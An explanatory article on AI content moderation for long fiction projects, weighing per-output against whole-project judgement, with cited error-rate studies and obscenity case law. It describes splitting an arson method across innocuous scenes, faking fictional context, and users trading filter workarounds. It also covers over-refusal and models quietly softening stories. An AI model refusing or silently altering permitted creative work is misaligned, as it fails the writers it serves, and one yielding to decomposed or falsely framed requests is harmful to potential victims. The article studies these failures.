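# Moderating long creative projects: judging each output or the work as a whole

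## Outputs, conversations and projects: what a safety decision can judge

Many people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write fiction. Some draft novels scene by scene. Others run role-play campaigns in which the model speaks for every character but one, or use image models to draw a comic panel by panel. The work can last for weeks and fill dozens of separate conversations. The companies that run these models moderate their output by setting rules about what a model may produce and refusing, blocking or removing what breaks them. For a long creative work, it is unclear how much of the work a moderation decision should take into account. A page from the middle of a murder novel may alarm a stranger but seem ordinary to someone who has read the two hundred pages before it.

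An *item* is a single output, such as a scene, a reply or an image. A *project* is all the items, instructions and notes that belong to one creative work, which may span many sessions. *Item-by-item moderation* means deciding on each item without using what came before it. *Context-aware moderation* also means deciding on one item at a time, but using some or all of what came before. *Whole-project moderation* bases decisions on the project's accumulated content and direction.

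### A thriller in forty scenes

In an invented case, a novelist spends six weeks writing a crime thriller with a chatbot. The antagonist, Ruddock, collects debts for a loan shark and burns down the premises of people who do not pay. The novelist keeps an outline and a character sheet, pastes both into a new conversation whenever the old one gets too long, and asks for one scene at a time. In scene 12, Ruddock sends a shopkeeper a letter that names her daughter's school. In scene 23, he sets fire to a warehouse with a man inside. In scene 38, the shopkeeper testifies against him. A safety decision about this book could rest on any of five units.

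| Unit | What it contains | In the thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One output | The text of Ruddock's letter |
| Exchange | One request and the reply to it | The novelist's request for the letter, and the letter |
| Conversation | All exchanges in one session | An afternoon's work on scenes 11 to 13 |
| Project | Everything that belongs to the work | Outline, character sheet, forty scenes, discarded drafts |
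| Account | Everything one user does on the service | The thriller, a second novel, questions about tax |

The units can overlap, since one account can hold several projects and two co-authors can spread one project over two accounts. Practical limits also affect which unit to judge. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of messages on a gaming platform, observes that the same message can be benign or part of grooming, depending on the conversation around it. The researchers therefore grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of fifty lines each. Fifty lines, far fewer than the thousands in a novel, kept the back-and-forth visible and stayed short enough for human reviewers and for language models, which tend to underuse information in the middle of a long text.

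### Where the decisions happen

The earliest safety decision is the model's own decision whether to refuse. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic trains Claude to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to distinguish careful discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to cause harm. A model's input normally includes the current conversation, so it can take the thriller's outline into account if the novelist has pasted it in.

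A *guard model* is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each to detect one kind of harm. When one flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply (its examples are spam and malware), and it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. In fiction, the same technique could soften a villain without any visible refusal. That would be *narrative-level damage*, meaning harm that moderation does to a story as a story.

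Account review comes later and can look further back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag a conversation or account, which trained staff then assess alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because automated tools may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that outside reports can also start a case. Enforcement can also extend beyond one person's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes blocks on an individual user's identifier in an outside application and warns that repeated violations can lead to the developer's whole organisation losing access. The guide ties the identifier blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry, so writing a thriller would not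 trigger them.

Where a safety check runs does not determine how much text it judges. A guard model can read a single message or a long transcript, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* lists detection on single prompts alongside "context-aware classifiers". A safety decision can also use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI did not design them for fiction. In these descriptions, both companies write about messages, conversations, patterns and accounts, but neither sets out a way to recognise that forty requests belong to one project, such as a book.

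For some content, it makes no difference whether moderators judge a single output, a conversation or a whole project. OpenAI bans accounts that coax its models into stories placing minors in sexual situations, even when the stories are presented as fiction. A rule like this, which applies to every item regardless of context, is a *hard limit*.

### Two ways the parts and the whole come apart

Each output can pass review even if the project as a whole is harmful. Suppose a second user copies the novelist's outline but wants to burn down a real building. Across the forty scenes, this user asks what Ruddock buys, how he gives himself time to leave, and how he misleads the investigators. Each answer is a line or two of plausible detail, but together they amount to a method for arson.

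Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this mismatch a formal definition. A session S is a series of turns t₁ to tₙ, each made up of a user's message and the model's response. A score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1 rates the risk of a turn from that turn alone, and a filter steps in when the score reaches a threshold τ. A session shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if three conditions hold:

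- the session as a whole violates the policy, written y(S) = 1;
- no single turn reaches the threshold, so max g(tᵢ) < τ;
- some scoring function G that also uses the earlier turns does reach its own threshold θ at some point in the session.

The last condition limits the term to harm that a scorer with memory could detect. The middle condition makes the term depend on which scorer is used, since a more sensitive g might flag one of the arsonist's questions on its own, and the session would then no longer count. Mishra and colleagues had workplace assistants and similar general conversations in mind, and their main test sessions are eight turns long. Their definition also applies to a forty-scene book, but their results may not hold for one.

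Companies have seen this pattern in practice, though outside fiction. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, reports a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed them. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a plainer example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the click itself is the same in both cases.

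The opposite mismatch falls outside the definition by Mishra and colleagues, but their notation can express it as y(S) = 0 with g(tᵢ) ≥ τ for at least one turn. An item looks harmful although the project is plainly legitimate. Ruddock's letter is the obvious candidate. Read alone, it is a threat against a child, addressed to her mother, but in the book it is a turning point set out in the outline weeks earlier. For this mismatch, the recorded example does come from play. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. Such texts are full of weapon names and damage figures, but anyone who knows they are about a game can see that they are harmless.

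### How people write fiction with AI

How often these mismatches matter depends on what people write, and the companies that hold most of the records publish little about it. The fullest public picture comes from *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), which uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users agreed to publication in exchange for access. The researchers screened out conversations that were probably not fiction, then gave a language model the first three exchanges of each remaining one and asked whether the user was requesting fiction, in a broad sense that includes role-play, fan fiction and erotica. They also labelled 300 conversations by hand. Measured against those labels, the model was right in 97% of the cases it called fiction and found 94% of the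 fiction, but it found only 69% of the sexually explicit material.

Of 573,453 English conversations, 195,271 (34%) involved fiction, but 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction to 7.1%.

Heavy users mostly repeat themselves. Gupta and colleagues measured the share of a user's conversations that opened with a prompt nearly identical to an earlier one. It was 42% for the average user with at least two fiction conversations, 69% for the most active 2%, and 85% for the top ten. They call people who request the same story or a close variant for months "infinite story demanders". One of them started the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times. Another user returned to a time-travel romance in four or five sessions over a couple of weeks, changing a scarf into a magical scarf and adding a murderous father. Replies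 averaged 385 words.

The thriller is a simple case because it has an outline and forty scenes in order. Much of the fiction in WildChat consists of restarts and variants across separate conversations, so a system for judging whole projects would first have to work out which conversations belong together. Repetition also means that a moderator judges nearly the same item many times and could make an error each time.

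WildChat marks a conversation as toxic if either of two automatic tools flags any single turn in it. Gupta and colleagues report counts in which 35% of the fiction conversations are marked. From the same counts, we can calculate that about 7% of the other conversations are marked, and that fiction makes up about 71% of all marked conversations. The marks can't be used to tell whether the tools or the users were at fault. Over a quarter of the fiction was sexually explicit, and some of it may well have broken OpenAI's rules. But if a filter judges conversations by their worst single turn, most of those it flags will be fiction, at least among users like these.

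WildChat's conversations may not be typical of chatbot use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that "power" users were markedly overrepresented in WildChat. Generating text of any kind grew from 23% to 55% of tasks in WildChat, compared with 6% to 12% on Copilot. Other sources differ just as widely. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages involve games or role-play, although that category excludes ordinary story-writing. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports an "outsized popularity" of creative role-play. Fiction is probably a small share of chatbot use overall but a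 large share on some services and for some people.

Character.AI is one of those services. Its users design characters, called bots, and share them for others to talk to. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the creators' written set-ups for 5.76 million bots and analysed 2,468 of them: 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. They also drew on 2,078 posts from Reddit forums. The two uses that stood out were intimate role-play, which 63% of the popular set-ups invited, and narrative exploration, where user and bot build a story together. Violence featured in 22% of the popular set-ups and 12% of the random ones, and 8% of the popular ones involved the mafia or other organised crime.

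These figures describe what creators wanted from a bot at the start. The study did not observe the chats, so it could not measure how many violent set-ups led to violent scenes. The Reddit posts give some sense of what happened next. Users complained that filters stopped a reply midway or broke off a scene near its climax. A smaller group complained that bots turned sexual without prompting. Some of the frustrated users traded ways to get around the filters, which shows that clumsy blocking can push people with legitimate stories towards the behaviour that moderators look for in abusers.

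### False blocks and missed abuse

A *false block* is a refusal or removal of material that the rules allow. *Missed abuse* is the opposite error, in which material that the rules forbid gets through. *Over-refusal* is a model's tendency to decline requests it should fulfil, which produces false blocks.

Both errors depend on the rule in force. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models under several rules. One counts content as unsafe only if it gives actionable details of a harmful procedure. Another counts it as unsafe if violence or other sensitive expressions are explicit, severe or dominant, whether or not anyone means harm. The warehouse fire in scene 23 could pass under the procedural rule and fail under the other. The models did not always follow the rule they were given. Under the procedural rule, some models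 blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure.

With the rule fixed, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because most filters give a text a risk score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a guard model gives Ruddock's letter a risk of 0.7. A real extortionist's letter uses much the same words, so it also gets 0.7. No threshold can separate the two letters, because the difference between them lies outside the text. A threshold of 0.6 wrongly blocks the novelist along with the extortionist, while a threshold of 0.8 lets both letters through and so helps the extortionist.

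Context can supply that difference, but users can fake context. An extortionist can type "for my novel" or paste in an outline. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small, fast guard model, lists two weaknesses as future work: oversensitivity to harmless trigger words, and harmful intent framed as role-play. Anthropic's older classifiers showed both in fiction. They flagged the Dungeons & Dragons statistics, but they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster that *Clio* labels "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play. Anthropic treated the rest as possible misses, but it relied on another model's rating of how worrying each conversation looked, so some may have been acceptable fiction.

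A better filter can reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute handles most conversations and passes doubtful exchanges to a second check, where the previous system might have refused a harmless request outright. For the novelist, much depends on how much text the second check covers, because even a stronger model that reads only Ruddock's letter must judge it without the surrounding context.

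## Judging each output on its own

Under item-by-item moderation, each of the thriller's forty scenes goes through the same short procedure.

### From text to decision

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free classifier that developers can call from their own applications, works this way. The application sends it a text, such as Ruddock's letter, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including violence, threatening harassment and advice on illicit acts. Each score is the classifier's confidence that the text contains that kind of material, not a measure of severity, so a restrained murder scene can score as high for violence as a gory one.

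The next step is to compare each score with a threshold. If s(x, c) is the score of text x in category c, and τ(c) is the threshold for that category, the filter flags x when

s(x, c) ≥ τ(c) for at least one category c.

One high score is enough, even if the others are low. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard built into the model that writes the text, uses the same rule with separate thresholds for requests and replies. The rule works for a text of any length. Here, x is a single scene.

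Writers usually can't see the thresholds. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, note that OpenAI publishes its categories but not the score at which an output becomes a violation. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, worked out the thresholds for an older version of the system. They collected 269,578 results and found the highest score that wasn't flagged and the lowest that was in each category. The threshold was about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content and 0.42 for harassment, but only about 0.01 for self-harm instructions. Such a low threshold makes sense if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

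OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. An application can withhold a flagged scene, show a warning, pass it to a human reviewer or have the model write something milder. OpenAI's endpoint scores a reply only once it is complete, whereas *PGuard* scores it as the model writes. Of the unsafe replies that *PGuard* detected in tests on general safety benchmarks, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. In a novel, a verdict that early would rest on a scene's opening paragraphs, which give even less context than the whole scene.

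### How false blocks add up

A filter that rarely errs on a single text can still err somewhere in almost every long project. Suppose it wrongly blocks an acceptable item with probability p. The item passes with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, meaning that a block on one scene makes a block on another neither more nor less likely, all n items pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

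1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False-block rate per item | 10 scenes | 40 scenes | 300 role-play turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 95% |
| 4% | 34% | 80% | over 99.9% |

If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of outputs, about one in three forty-scene novels loses at least one scene, and nearly every 300-turn campaign loses at least one turn. Many services also check the request as well as the reply. A forty-scene novel then goes through eighty checks, and if each wrongly blocks 1% of the time, the chance of losing at least one scene rises to 55%. To keep the risk for a 300-turn campaign below 5%, a filter could wrongly block no more than about one turn in 5,800.

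Measured rates are much higher than that. *PGuard* compares several guard models on ordinary traffic that it treats as benign. On replies from WildChat, a collection with a lot of fiction, the share flagged ranged from 1.4% for WildGuard to 10.4% for PolyGuard. On Alpaca, a set of simpler instructions, the same two models flagged 0.35% and 1.15%. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, but 1% still looks optimistic for fiction-heavy traffic.

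Developers tend to judge error rates one prompt at a time. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built around harmless uses of alarming words, and concludes that the guard does not tend to over-refuse. At that rate, a writer who sends forty prompts of similar difficulty has an 86% chance of at least one false block. Most scenes in a novel are easier to judge than XSTest's prompts, but a crime thriller has more hard ones than most novels.

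Role-play may be harder still. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested four detectors on 218 harmless prompts that told a model to adopt a role or a style of response. The detectors wrongly flagged between 7% and 34% of them. These prompts accompanied questions about images and were not turns in a story, so the figures don't show how often a filter would wrongly block turns in a role-play campaign. They suggest, though, that the form of role-play alone can trigger a filter.

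### When errors cluster

A filter's errors on one novel are not independent, because the scenes share a villain, a setting and a vocabulary. If the filter wrongly blocks one scene with the villain, it will probably wrongly block others. This clustering doesn't change the total number of false blocks, but it concentrates them on fewer writers.

A filter that wrongly blocks an average of 1% of scenes will make 400 false blocks across a thousand forty-scene novels. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 331 novels, most of which lose a single scene. If the filter instead wrongly blocks a fifth of the scenes in 50 of the novels and none in the other 950, the average is still 1%, but each of those 50 novels loses about eight scenes. A writer can work around one missing scene, but losing eight, probably all with the same character, may mean giving up the character or the book.

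If projects have different false-block rates and p is the average of those rates, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives an upper limit on the share of projects with at least one false block.

The audit by Mahomed and colleagues shows this kind of clustering in fiction. They had GPT-3.5 write scripts from synopses of every first-season episode of 100 popular American television shows, usually four or six scripts per episode, and ran the results through OpenAI's endpoint, which flagged 18.6% of them. By our calculation, if the flags had been independent, about 62% of episodes would have had at least one flagged script, but only 46.6% did. The flags were concentrated in certain shows, with more than 45% of scripts flagged for *Daredevil*, *Game of Thrones* and three others. Scripts for crime, horror, fantasy and science fiction shows were significantly more likely to be flagged. Still, 96% of shows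 had at least one flagged script.

Some of these flags were correct under OpenAI's categories, and both the models and the endpoint date from 2023. The pattern still matters when reading a published error rate, because an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for a crime novelist.

Subject matter can have the same effect as genre. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged speech about identity groups more often than other speech. The reasons for these flags followed stereotypes. Text about disability tended to trigger self-harm or health categories, and text about non-Christian religions tended to trigger violence or hate. A novel with a disabled narrator could therefore be wrongly flagged in every chapter.

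Resubmitting the same text seldom helps. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three classifiers five times on each of 258 counselling transcripts. Only a few results varied, and those changes typically did not alter the overall verdict. A misreading can therefore become permanent for writers who rework one premise, such as the WildChat user whose time-travel romance Gupta and colleagues traced through more than thirty similar conversations.

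### Why a single scene misleads a classifier

A classifier can correctly detect violence in a scene that an application shouldn't block. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and its own example is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. A perfect classifier would therefore flag the warehouse fire in scene 23. The application makes a mistake if it treats the presence of violence as proof of a violation. Mahomed and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 69% of 81 real television scripts, including half of those with the mild rating TV-PG.

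Length probably contributed to that result. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about twenty times the length of the generated ones, and a longer text has more passages that can raise its score. A novelist who submits whole chapters may therefore see more flags than one who submits short scenes, even for the same book.

Other errors come from reacting to single words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with a blocklist that rejects any text containing a listed sexual term, whatever the context. Agreement between the guards and the list ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentences with sexual vocabulary are often sexual, so this agreement doesn't prove that the guards react to words alone. But guards that weighed context well should disagree with the list when a listed term is used innocently.

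A villain's voice causes a different problem, because in fiction the writer of a sentence is not its speaker. *GLiGuard* lists sentences that its guard model flagged as crime although the benchmark counts them as safe. One reads, "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially." A user who wrote this could be confessing to planned insurance fraud, but in the thriller it could be a warehouse owner explaining himself to Ruddock. OpenAI's category for suicidal intent covers text in which "the speaker" expresses that intent, and a scene on its own may not show whether the speaker is a character. A comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) recalled that a chatbot refused a request for dark material because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide".

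Philosophers distinguish between using a slur to insult someone and mentioning it, as when talking about the word or reporting that someone said it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how filters flag posts that repeat a hateful phrase in order to oppose it. A novel about a racist sheriff may likewise quote him in order to condemn him, but the chapters that condemn him may be far from the scene in which he speaks.

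More explicit instructions may not solve this. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed as terms of pride or solidarity. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and none of the systems reliably agreed with them. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The meaning of fictional dialogue can depend just as heavily on who is speaking to whom, though the study did not test fiction.

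A better rule can correct some errors without any view of the wider project. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image filters that can switch between rule sets, includes a rule set for gaming and creative platforms. It allows graphic violence in games, films and anime but blocks real bloodshed without fictional framing. The filter still judges one image at a time, so it has to identify fictional violence from that image alone. This is easy with a cartoon panel and much harder with a photorealistic image.

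### Fourteen tools and the people who use them

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how such filters affect creative work. The team first read the moderation policies of 14 web-based text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, as they stood in late 2024. The companies were all headquartered in the United States, and their policies were spread across 44 pages of terms, guidelines and help articles.

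The researchers then looked at what users had posted on seven Reddit forums, which covered six of the tools. A keyword search found 5,185 posts. The researchers removed those unrelated to moderation of creative tasks, then drew a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. At least two people coded each one.

The policies covered what users must not do in much more detail than how the filters work. Seven tools' policies referred to automated detection, and five referred to human review. Twelve made users ultimately responsible for both their inputs and the outputs. Many of the rules applied to "content" in general, without distinguishing between answering a question and writing a story.

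Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned account restrictions. A writer who lost a scene but kept their account usually had no way to appeal. Only three tools invited feedback on questionable content decisions. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. Appeals could also be slow, and one user reported waiting five months to recover an account.

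On Reddit, the researchers found examples of all six tools successfully blocking content, including pornography, scams and hate speech, and some users welcomed this. Users of all six also complained that moderation ignored the creative context. For five of the six, users described false blocks and inconsistent decisions. One image generator rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait, and another rejected "cutting board" in a request for a picture of a kitchen. A request for Batman and Catwoman's wedding failed, while one for Nightwing and Starfire's succeeded.

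Some of the damage occurred without a visible block. One writer said that whenever the hero of a fight scene suffered a setback, ChatGPT had him recover at once and defeat the villain for good. Gao and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to companies training models towards widely accepted values, not to a separate filter. Whatever the cause, these changes harm the story, and a count of refusals would miss them. Another user grew so wary of warnings that they stopped trying ideas and then stopped using the tool.

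These findings show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. People who post about moderation are more likely to have had trouble with it, and the researchers could not check whether the prompts were as harmless as users claimed. ChatGPT dominated the discussion, while Perplexity accounted for only one post in the sample. The study also left out Character.AI, which people use mainly for long role-play. The tools have changed since 2024.

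Gao and colleagues recommend clearer explanations, published lists of banned words and, when a filter is likely to be wrong, softer responses such as a warning, a mask over the content or a modified output. Modifying the output is a doubtful improvement for fiction because, unlike a warning, it changes the text, and the novelist may not notice that Ruddock has been softened until several later scenes depend on the change.

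### The case for judging items alone

Despite these errors, item-by-item moderation has practical advantages, most plainly its lower cost. Checking each scene of a forty-scene book once takes 40 scene-readings, while rereading everything so far each time a scene arrives takes 820. For a 300-turn campaign, the count rises from 300 to 45,150. Summaries and stored calculations can reduce the difference, but they introduce their own errors. Single-item checks are also getting cheaper. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a classifier that reaches its verdicts in one pass, without writing out any reasoning, and *PGuard* added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the cost of running a large model.

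Checks that take little computation can also run quickly, so the filter can act before a reader sees a harmful reply, without making the reader wait. A separate filter is easy to maintain as well. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that developers can update one without changing the model it protects, although its fixed categories may miss subtler harms.

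Judging each output on its own also helps protect privacy. A filter that judges one scene at a time can discard the text as soon as it reaches a verdict. It doesn't need to store drafts, profile the writer or guess which conversations belong to the same book. That matters to a novelist with an unpublished manuscript, and perhaps more to someone whose role-play is intimate. False alarms also don't carry over, so wrongly flagging scene 12 doesn't make the filter more likely to flag scene 13.

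Single-item decisions are also comparatively easy to audit. A reviewer who has the text, the classifier version and the threshold can run the check again, and OpenAI suggests keeping categories and scores for audit trails. Mahomed and colleagues could test the endpoint from outside because each verdict depended on a text they could supply. But an audit trail is of little use if nobody can rerun the classifier that produced it. Within weeks of their audit, OpenAI had replaced the version they tested, and the old one no longer seemed to be available.

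Judging each output on its own also means treating writers equally. A published author and someone who opened an account that morning get the same verdict on the same letter, apart from small random variations. A system that considered reputation would favour writers with a long record. But treating identical texts alike does not guarantee that different groups of writers fare equally well. If a classifier links disability with self-harm, the error affects everyone who writes about disability, and it probably affects disabled authors more than others.

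The strongest argument for judging each output on its own is that faked context outside the output can't affect the decision. If an extortionist invents a novel outline or spends an hour on harmless scenes before requesting an extortion letter, a filter that checks only the letter will treat it the same way. However, a user can still put a fictional frame inside the text itself. The approach also fails against an arsonist who spreads a method over forty scenes.

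## How law and age ratings judge passages and whole works

Courts have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a few passages are enough to condemn a book. Most of the cases concern obscenity, a category of sexual material that governments may ban even where the law protects free speech. Ruddock's threats and fires would not count as obscenity in the United States. The cases are still useful for moderation because judges had to decide whether to judge a passage, a magazine item or a whole novel, and explain why.

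### From passages to the whole book

*Regina v Hicklin* (1868) concerned an English pamphlet attacking the practice of confession. Chief Justice Cockburn's test was whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might come across it. *Obscene communication and publication offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2018) quotes the test, which does not mention judging a work by separate passages. American judges added that rule. In *United States v. Bennett* (1879), a federal court held that a jury could judge a book by its offending paragraphs alone.

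The *Bennett* rule resembles a filter that flags a text when any one score is too high, but its consequences were harsher. A court could ban a whole book over one chapter, whereas a filter blocks only the scene it flags.

Some state courts rejected this approach. When New York's highest court considered Théophile Gautier's novel *Mademoiselle de Maupin*, Judge Andrews observed that selected paragraphs from Chaucer or the Bible might also break the law if printed alone.

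The federal courts changed their approach with James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which follows the thoughts of several characters through about eighteen hours, often in coarse language. Customs officers seized a copy, and its American publisher, Random House, went to court. Judge John Woolsey found that Joyce had not written the book with pornographic intent. In the opinion, which the University of Sydney reproduces as *Judge Woolsey's decision on 'Ulysses'* (2014), he explained that he also had to determine the book's effect, whatever Joyce had intended. He concluded that the book as a whole was a tragic and powerful commentary on people's inner lives.

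The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision by two votes to one in *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses* (1934). The majority conceded that many long passages were obscene "under any fair definition of the word", but found that they helped to portray the characters and had little effect on such a long book as a whole. It held that the proper test was the book's "dominant effect". As evidence, a court could consider how relevant the objectionable parts were to the theme and what respected critics thought of the work.

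Judge Manton, who dissented, listed 33 pages from a book of more than 760 and asked who could doubt the book was obscene after reading them. He also refused to give fiction the allowance that courts made for medical books, because he thought novels existed only to amuse. He and the majority largely agreed about what was on those pages but disagreed about whether the rest of the book mattered.

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected judging a book by the effect of isolated passages on the most susceptible readers, a test it attributed to *Hicklin*. Under that test, legitimate writing about sex could be found obscene. The Court instead asked whether the dominant theme of the material, taken as a whole, appealed to the "prurient interest" (roughly, lustful interest) of the average person, by the community standards of the time.

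Defendants could still be convicted under the whole-work test, as Roth was. The trial judge had already told his jury not to consider "detached or separate portions", and the jury still convicted him of mailing obscene material. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

### The three parts of the Miller test

The current American test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had sent a restaurant five unrequested brochures advertising sexually explicit books and a film. The Supreme Court set aside his conviction and sent the case back for the lower court to apply a new three-part test. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

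| Part | What the jury must find | "Taken as a whole"? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work appeals to prurient interest | Yes |
| (b) | The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | No |
| (c) | The work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | Yes |

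Part (b) leaves out the phrase "taken as a whole", so a single passage can apparently satisfy it. On that reading, a work W with passages x₁ to xₙ is obscene only if

- W as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
- at least one passage xᵢ is patently offensive in the way the law defines; and
- W as a whole lacks serious value.

If the novelist adds an explicit scene between two adults to the thriller, that scene might satisfy part (b) by itself, but the book would be obscene only if all forty scenes, taken together, also satisfied the other two parts. A moderation system could similarly let a single scene trigger a review, then decide the outcome based on the whole project.

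A work also now needs more value to be protected. Under a 1966 test, prosecutors had to prove that a book was "utterly without redeeming social value", which the *Miller* majority considered virtually impossible. Since 1973, part (c) has required the value to be serious, so a little is no longer enough.

### When the rest of the work is no defence

In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the Supreme Court warned that adding a little serious material, such as a quotation from Voltaire on a book's flyleaf, would not rescue an otherwise obscene publication. That remark did not decide the case, which the publisher, Kois, won. His underground newspaper had printed two small photographs of a naked couple embracing, next to an article about the arrest of one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. The article described the pictures as similar to those the police had seized. The Court found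 that the photographs were relevant to the article's theme and that the article was not "a mere vehicle" for them. It did not decide whether Wisconsin could have banned the photographs by themselves.

The newspaper had also printed a frank poem about sex. The Court gave weight to the poem's placement among other poems in a two-page spread, which suggested an attempt at serious art.

The same reasoning helps identify some faked context in AI writing. The extortionist's "for my novel" justifies the threatening letter no more than the Voltaire quotation justifies an obscene book. A forty-scene outline in which the letter drives the plot is closer to the newspaper article. But relevance is a weak safeguard against someone who builds a real story. The arsonist who copies the thriller's outline can make every question about fuel and timing relevant to the plot.

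Justice Douglas agreed with the result in *Kois* but objected to the method. He thought judges' examination of a newspaper's themes was highly subjective and an unfit basis for fines or prison. Whole-work moderation is open to the same objection, since two reviewers can disagree about a novel's main theme.

Some material remains illegal however good the rest of the work is. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a state law against distributing films and photographs of children in sexual performances, whether or not the material was obscene. The Court explained that the *Miller* questions had no connection with the harm, because a child may have been abused to make a film whether or not the film as a whole appeals to prurient interest, and its artistic value makes no difference to that child. Circulating the recording adds to the harm. The Court therefore held that such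 material "need not be considered as a whole".

The ruling applies only to visual material made with real children. The Court noted that written descriptions and other depictions that don't involve a live performance or a recording of one keep their constitutional protection unless they are obscene. AI developers' hard limits on sexual content involving minors often also cover fictional characters in text.

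*Ferber* is still a useful guide to when context should matter. Judging the whole work makes sense when the feared harm is the work's effect on its readers, because the surrounding chapters can change that effect, but not when the harm happens independently of the story. By analogy, a working method for arson is as dangerous in a novel as in a manual, since a reader can copy it and ignore the plot. The Court did not consider such instructions, and the comparison is looser because they can be written without harming anyone.

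### A novel, a magazine or a chat

Under section 1 of Britain's *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an "article" is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. If the article contains "two or more distinct items", it is obscene if any one of them, taken as a whole, has this effect.

The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *R v Anderson* (1972), a case about the "School Kids" issue of the magazine *Oz*. As Ormerod and Laird explain, a court must judge a novel as a whole but test each item in a magazine individually, and one obscene item makes the whole magazine obscene. The Court of Appeal nevertheless quashed the obscenity conviction, because the trial judge had given the jury the impression that "obscene" simply meant filthy or repulsive.

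A later case, *Goring* (1999), extended the approach to films and let the judge decide whether an article is a single item. Ormerod and Laird warn that juries may then give too much weight to a work's "purple passages", the problem the whole-work rule was meant to solve.

Section 1 doesn't define a "distinct item". For AI fiction, a workable test would be whether an item keeps its meaning without the others. Ruddock's letter doesn't, because its meaning depends on who he is and what the shopkeeper does next, so the thriller resembles a novel, as does a comic drawn panel by panel. A folder of unrelated portraits is more like a magazine. So are many of the WildChat conversations in which users restarted one scene hundreds of times, because each restart can be understood without the rest.

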